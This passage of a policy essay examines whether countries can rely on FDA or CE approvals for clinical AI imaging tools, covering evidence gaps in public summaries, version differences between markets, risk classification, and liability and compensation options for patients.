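A country with only a few device reviewers can't repeat the FDA's work for every product. In its model framework for device regulation, WHO advises such countries to start with basic controls, such as registering products and acting on safety problems, and to rely on trusted regulators for much of the assessment. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has prepared a guide for regulators that want to set up reliance programmes.

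Under WHO's guidance on reliance, a regulator has to establish that the product it is considering is the same as the one the other regulator assessed. This condition is particularly important for AI. A batch of needles is fairly easy to check, but a nodule finder can keep its name through several updates, so a regulator would need to compare the version number, the intended purpose and preferably the operating point. If the manufacturer then updates the tool in America, the regulator needs to know whether its own hospitals will get the same update.

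Singapore's Health Sciences Authority varies how much it relies on earlier approvals from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan and the United States. A device with at least one of these approvals can qualify for a shorter evaluation, and some lower-risk devices with more approvals or a clean safety record can qualify for faster routes. The device's intended purpose must match the one approved abroad, so a company can't use an American clearance for finding nodules to register software that also estimates the risk of cancer.

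Countries can also rely on only part of a foreign decision. India lets some manufacturers skip a local clinical investigation if certain other jurisdictions have approved the device, but India still decides whether to license it. In August 2026 the government proposed adding the EU to that list, according to IANS's *Govt proposes amendments to speed market access for eligible medical devices* (2026). Under its rules, India also considers whether there is any reason to expect a new device to behave differently in the Indian population, much like the British check for local differences.

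A small regulator may see much less evidence than the one it relies on. The FDA publishes summaries of 510(k) clearances, but a summary may not show how a tool performed on each make of scanner. WHO has a scheme to address this problem for laboratory and other diagnostic tests it has already assessed. With the manufacturer's consent, it shares its confidential reports with participating national regulators, which aim to decide within 90 days whether to approve the test. The scheme doesn't cover software that finds nodules, but regulators could share their reviews of AI tools in the same way.

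Smaller regulators also need to know when a tool is recalled or restricted in the country that approved it. For example, the FDA might clear a tool in March, a smaller country might register it in June, and the manufacturer might recall it in September. As a condition of registration, the smaller country's regulator could require the manufacturer to report any such recall or restriction within a few days and to name a local company that can contact the hospitals.

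## Is recognition enough for clinical AI?

Recognition can spare a good AI tool a second full review, but it isn't enough to protect foreign patients. Many American clearances come with little published evidence, companies sell different versions of a tool in different countries, and no approval shows how a tool performs on a particular hospital's scanners. Recognition also doesn't give an injured patient anyone to sue. Local testing, insurance and contracts can fill some of these gaps, and parts of each already exist.

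### The argument for recognition

A country that accepts another country's approval makes four assumptions:

1. The first regulator's review was sound.
2. The review covered the questions that matter in the second country.
3. The product is the same in both countries.
4. Each country will hear about problems that the other one discovers later.

If all four are true, a second review only repeats work. The UK government argues that using foreign approvals gets devices to patients faster and lets regulators and manufacturers focus their resources on more innovative products. According to RAPS (2025), the MHRA wants its domestic route to concentrate on technologies that no other market has yet, including AI. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the British and American regulators agreed in April 2026 to explore mutual recognition.

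Delay can also harm patients. In the second Scottish breast screening study, an AI tool helped radiologists find 11 cancers that routine screening had missed. If a duplicate review had blocked the tool's use, those cancers would probably have been found later.

### How good was the first review?

The first review of an American AI device is nearly always a comparison with an earlier device, known as 510(k) clearance. Shermatov, Robin and Geuna (2026), in *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry*, report that about 94% of the 1,247 devices on the FDA's list in December 2025 were cleared this way. According to Lin and colleagues, about a third of the AI devices with this clearance descend from devices without AI. The earlier device may also have been recalled. Hillis, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence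 in radiology*, cite research on medical devices in general which found that descendants of recalled devices are more likely to be recalled themselves.

Lin and colleagues also read the FDA's public summaries of 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023, and recorded what each one reported.

| Information in the public summary | Devices that reported it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 368 (53.3%) |
| Sample size | 323 (46.7%) |
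| Sensitivity | 166 (24.0%) |
| Number of study sites | 127 (18.4%) |
| Separate results for groups such as men and women | 60 (8.7%) |
| Patients' demographic characteristics | 31 (4.5%) |
| Outcomes for patients, such as survival | 3 (under 1%) |

Only six summaries described a randomised trial. Among the summaries that reported each figure, the median sample size was 300 patients and the median number of sites was four. The share of devices with results reported for separate groups rose from 2.5% among older devices to 19.3% among those cleared from 2021 onwards, but the share with safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

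A newer study, *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026), looked for evidence more directly useful to a second country. It screened 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 and excluded 586 that contained nothing relevant to its criteria for trustworthy AI. Of the remaining 519, 174 (33.5%) described validation at several institutions, on different equipment or on outside data. If none of the excluded summaries did, the share of all 1,105 is about 16%. The study also found no significant improvement over the five years in how many summaries had evidence on at least three of its six criteria.

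Both studies measured what the FDA publishes, but its reviewers see more. A study missing from the public summary may be in the confidential file. This is a fair defence of the FDA, but it doesn't help a hospital or a foreign regulator that has only the summary.

Europe publishes even less clinical evidence than the United States. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* compared eye-imaging tools in the EU, Britain, Australia and the United States, and found details of the main clinical trials only on the FDA's website. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an email in which a notified body said that such bodies work on behalf of the manufacturer and regard clinical data as commercially sensitive. So when Britain accepts a CE mark without its own review, British hospitals rely on evidence that they usually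 can't read.

Recalls are a poor guide to whether devices with a lighter review cause more trouble later. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, studied 28,556 American devices of all kinds. Of the recalled devices, 97% had a 510(k) clearance, the lighter review, but many devices take that route. The hazard of a recall was 2.7 times as high for devices with premarket approval, the stricter review, and the hazard of a high-risk recall was 7.3 times as high. This doesn't mean that stricter review makes devices worse, because premarket approval is for the most dangerous products, and a fault in one of those is more likely to need a recall.

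### Older comparisons of American and European approvals

Two well-known studies compared approvals in the United States and Europe, but both cover a period before the EU's current device regulation applied.

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010. The United States also approved 206 of them, and Europe had approved 63% of those 206 first, according to Fierce Biotech's *Devices first approved in EU more likely to encounter safety issues*. Safety alerts or recalls followed for 27% of the devices that Europe approved first, compared with 14% of those that the United States approved first. The study wasn't about AI, and it can't show how today's European rules perform.

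Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger compared AI devices approved from 2015 to 2020. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* reports that they found 240 devices with a CE mark and 222 with FDA approval, and that 27% of these 462 were on sale in both markets. But 462 is the sum of the two lists, so it counts every shared device twice. If about 125 devices were on both lists, the overlap was 37% of the distinct devices, and more than half of each region's devices were also on sale in the other. Even in that period, recognition would have avoided duplicate reviews for a large part of the market.

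The same review describes the comparison as outdated, because Europe's old rules were more permissive than the FDA's but the new regulation is supposed to be much stricter. Hillis and colleagues, writing after the change, still thought that European procedures typically let radiology companies get broader features approved more easily. Neither approval is clearly stricter for every AI tool.

### Did the review ask the right questions?

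Even careful reviews by the FDA and a European notified body can leave a foreign hospital not knowing how well a tool will work on its own scanners. According to Hillis and colleagues, the FDA requires an AUC above 0.95 for one category of software that moves urgent scans up the queue, but has no minimum for many other categories. The EU sets no such minimum and looks at whether the evidence supports the manufacturer's claims. A hospital in Bristol, for example, would want to know how many nodules the tool will miss on its own CT scanner, but neither system requires that information.

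Regulators also use different criteria to classify devices by risk. Han and Ceross tested in March whether the EU's concepts of risk help predict how other countries classify devices (*Measuring Cross-Jurisdictional Transfer of Medical Device Risk Concepts with Explainable AI*, 2026). They used 141,942 records of all kinds of devices: 53,745 from the United States, 65,703 from China and 22,494 from the EU.

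The researchers took seven factors from the EU's classification rules, such as whether a device is implantable, invasive or sterile. They trained a model to predict each device's risk class from its written description, then added the seven factors and measured the improvement in F1 score. This score combines the share of a class's devices that the model finds with how often it is right when it assigns that class, and a perfect score is 1. If the three systems shared the same logic, the European factors should have raised the score in all three.

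The factors hardly helped. When the researchers extracted them the same way for all three systems, the score rose by 0.003 for the United States (from 0.894) and by 0.004 for China (from 0.822). With methods tailored to each country's records, the gain was 0.024 for China but still only 0.006 for the United States.

A model trained on American and Chinese devices was tested on European ones. It failed almost completely on class I, the EU's lowest class, with an F1 score of 0.001, and put 9,615 of the 9,819 class I devices in class II. This is probably because Europe's class I consists of devices that no stricter rule covers, while the other two systems list their class I products specifically. Without class I, the F1 score was 0.745. The three systems do agree on some things, such as putting implants in the highest class.

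I would not treat the near-zero gains as strong evidence that the countries' systems differ. The uniform method searched for keywords in device descriptions, and the European descriptions averaged just 36 characters. It improved predictions by only 0.006 even in the EU, where the factors came from. When the researchers instead took the factors from the classification rule recorded for each European device, the gain was 0.192, although that figure is inflated because the rule largely determines the class. The keyword search evidently missed most of the information, so it could also have missed real similarities between countries. Han and Ceross also say their results don't prove the systems incompatible.

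Still, the failure on class I is a useful warning for AI. In the review of eye-imaging tools, 10 of the 35 approved in the EU were in class I, where a manufacturer can usually declare compliance without a notified body. All three American approvals were in class II. A country that accepts a foreign approval because the device is "low risk" needs to check how the other country defines that term.

### Is it the same product?

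The clearest evidence that recognition can go wrong comes from Hillis and colleagues, who compared the findings that three chest X-ray tools could report in their European and American versions in early 2024.

| Company | Findings in the CE-marked version | Findings cleared by the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Annalise.ai | 124 | 5 |
| Lunit | 10 | 2 |
| Qure.ai | 15 | 1 |

The FDA may have cleared more findings since, but the comparison shows that products with the same name can differ greatly between markets. The American versions of the Annalise.ai and Lunit tools also showed the radiologist only whether a finding was present, while the European versions could mark where it was. *To buy or not to buy*, a guide for radiologists choosing AI software, explains that a manufacturer might narrow a product for its FDA application because the agency is so demanding.

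A British hospital could therefore rely on a CE mark to buy a tool that reports ten findings, or on FDA clearance to buy a version with the same name that reports two. Under the British plans, the CE-marked version would also avoid a British review before sale. A manufacturer with both approvals would have little reason to use its FDA clearance in Britain.

Even identical versions can behave differently after an update or on another scanner, and warnings about such problems often don't reach the other country. Better sharing would only partly solve this, because regulators can't warn each other about a fall in accuracy that neither has measured. Hillis and colleagues note that current monitoring focuses mainly on malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths, and that nobody has systematically tracked how well most radiology AI performs over time.

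### Would a second review be any better?

Supporters of recognition can accept most of these criticisms and still argue, with good reason, that a second review would have many of the same weaknesses. A British reviewer who reads the American file will find the same 300 patients from the same four sites. In Scotland, the screening service discovered that a CE-marked tool needed new thresholds only by using the service's own scans. Another regulator could have reviewed the paperwork at length without discovering this.

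I find this reply persuasive for tools with good clinical evidence, where the money for a second review would be better spent on testing the tool on local scans. The reply is weaker for a tool that reached the American market without any clinical study, because a second regulator could insist on one. If several countries recognise the first approval instead, the tool can spread to all of them without anyone requiring a study.

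### What recognition can't supply

If the EU accepted FDA clearances, the tool in the Vienna case would become lawful in Europe for the use the FDA cleared, but the woman's position would improve less than one might expect.

In variant (b), where the woman's scan is sent from Vienna to Boston, the radiologist might need permission to practise in Austria even with recognition. The woman would still have trouble suing the Boston clinic at home, and an Austrian judgment would be no easier to enforce in Massachusetts. Recognition also wouldn't require anyone to measure how many nodules the tool misses on Austrian scans.

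Recognition would help more in variant (c), where her Vienna doctor uses the tool online. The manufacturer could sell openly in Austria and, if the EU kept its present requirement, would have to appoint a representative who is liable for defects. But the woman could no longer ask a court to presume a defect because the manufacturer had sold the tool without European approval.

The consumer app in variant (d) would gain nothing, since the clearance is for software that helps radiologists.

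Plans for regulating AI often leave out compensation. Solaiman criticises the World Health Organization's 2023 recommendations on AI for health, which cover a product's whole life, for including no means of redress for patients. Recognising a tool's approval allows a hospital to buy it but does not settle who will pay if it misses a cancer. Members of Britain's commission on healthcare AI agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adoption, according to the MHRA's *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*.

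### What countries and hospitals could add

| Addition | What exists | What doesn't exist yet |
|---|---|---|
| Local testing and shared monitoring | Voluntary tests by hospitals | Recognition that ends if local results are poor; Britain's check for differences between countries is still a draft |
| A local representative with insurance | EU representatives liable for defects; a duty on manufacturers to have financial cover | A fixed minimum sum for AI tools |
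| Cover that follows the patient | National systems of liability insurance for treatment in each EU country | A single policy for AI errors wherever the patient lives |
| Contracts between hospitals | Any hospital can negotiate one | Rules that make the important terms compulsory |
| No-fault compensation | General schemes in New Zealand and the Nordic countries; limited funds in Austria | A fund for injuries from AI |

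A country could admit a foreign tool at a few hospitals for a year, on the condition that they test it on stored scans. It would extend the permission only if the results held up on each make of scanner. The hospitals would send their results to a shared database so that the next country considering the tool could use them.

The main danger is that the follow-up never happens. Drug regulators have granted conditional approvals for over 30 years, and Hillis and colleagues report that for many of these drugs, the promised trials were either never completed or failed to show a benefit. Manufacturers would find the follow-up harder to ignore if their permission expired automatically. Hillis and colleagues are hopeful that radiology software can do better, because some tools get immediate feedback on their accuracy. That works for a finding the radiologist can confirm on the spot, but a missed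 cancer may take a year or more to be discovered. Some manufacturers would also decide that a small country's market doesn't justify the extra work.

**A representative with insurance** would give a patient somebody to sue in her own country. The EU's device regulation already requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the device's risk and the company's size. But it sets no minimum amount, and a representative may be a small firm with few assets. In Laura Clarke's case, the Polish clinic's insurer owed her only a fraction of what her claim was worth. The representative is also liable only for defects, so this wouldn't help a patient whose radiologist used a sound tool carelessly.

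The EU's directive on cross-border healthcare requires each country to have a system of professional liability insurance, or an equivalent, for treatment on its territory. Since telemedicine counts as treatment in the provider's country, a Munich radiologist who reads scans from Vienna should fall under the German system, but no such rule covers Boston.

A policy that paid for an AI error wherever the patient lived would close this gap, but insurers would find it hard to price. They have few past claims to learn from, and a missed nodule can lead to a much larger award in one country than in another. For this reason, existing liability policies often cover only claims brought in certain countries. An insurer may also refuse to pay if a Boston radiologist needed an Austrian licence and didn't have one.

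The Vienna hospital can set rules in its contract with the Boston clinic without waiting for a new law. The contract can name the court and the applicable law, require the clinic to keep the images and the tool's scores, and set a deadline for passing on safety warnings. It can also require testing the tool on Viennese scans before it is used.

However, a contract normally binds only those who sign it. The manufacturer isn't a party, and the woman may not be able to enforce the Boston clinic's promise to the hospital. Austrian law lets the parties give her that right, so the hospital should ask for a clause that does. A large hospital may get one, but a small clinic that sends ten scans a year will probably have to accept the Boston clinic's standard terms.

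A no-fault compensation fund pays injured patients without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault. Solaiman points out that New Zealand and the Nordic countries have such schemes but most countries don't. Palaniappan and colleagues discuss a fund specifically for injuries from AI errors, modelled on the American programme for vaccine injuries. Such a fund would be especially useful to patients who can't prove a defect or carelessness, or can't find a court that will hear their case.

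Austria already has something similar on a smaller scale. Hospital patients there pay a small daily contribution into regional funds, which can compensate people harmed by treatment when the hospital's liability isn't clear. The woman could apply in variant (b), but the payments are limited and she would have to persuade the fund that a reading in Boston was part of her treatment in Vienna. In variant (a), where she chose to be treated in Boston, she would have little chance of being compensated.

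A compensation fund for clinical AI would need a definition of injury. Even a good tool misses some nodules, and compensating every patient with a missed nodule could be very expensive. If the fund paid only for misses that a competent radiologist would have avoided, many of the disputes about fault would return. The fund would also need a source of money. A levy of €1 on each of a million AI-read scans would pay for ten awards of €100,000, but countries would have to agree whether the levy is due where the scan is made or where the software runs.

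Contracts and local tests are the most practical of these additions because two hospitals can arrange them quickly. They don't protect patients who use an app without a hospital's involvement. Those patients would need insurance or a compensation fund.

### What a clinic can check first

Before a clinic uses an AI tool on a foreign patient, it can ask:

- Which version does it run, and does the approval cover this kind of patient and scan? *To buy or not to buy* advises buyers to find out how the American version differs from the one sold elsewhere.
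- Who will receive the report, and does the tool need approval in that country?
- Has anybody tested this version, at its current threshold, on scans from the same model of scanner? If not, the radiologist can read the scan without the tool.
- Is there evidence that the tool helps patients? *Artificial intelligence tools in clinical neuroradiology* warns that official permission doesn't necessarily show that a tool is clinically useful, and recommends close monitoring once it is in use.
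- May the radiologist read scans for a patient in that country, and would her insurance cover a claim there?
- Who will keep the images, the version number and the tool's output?
- If the manufacturer recalls the tool next year, who will tell the patient?
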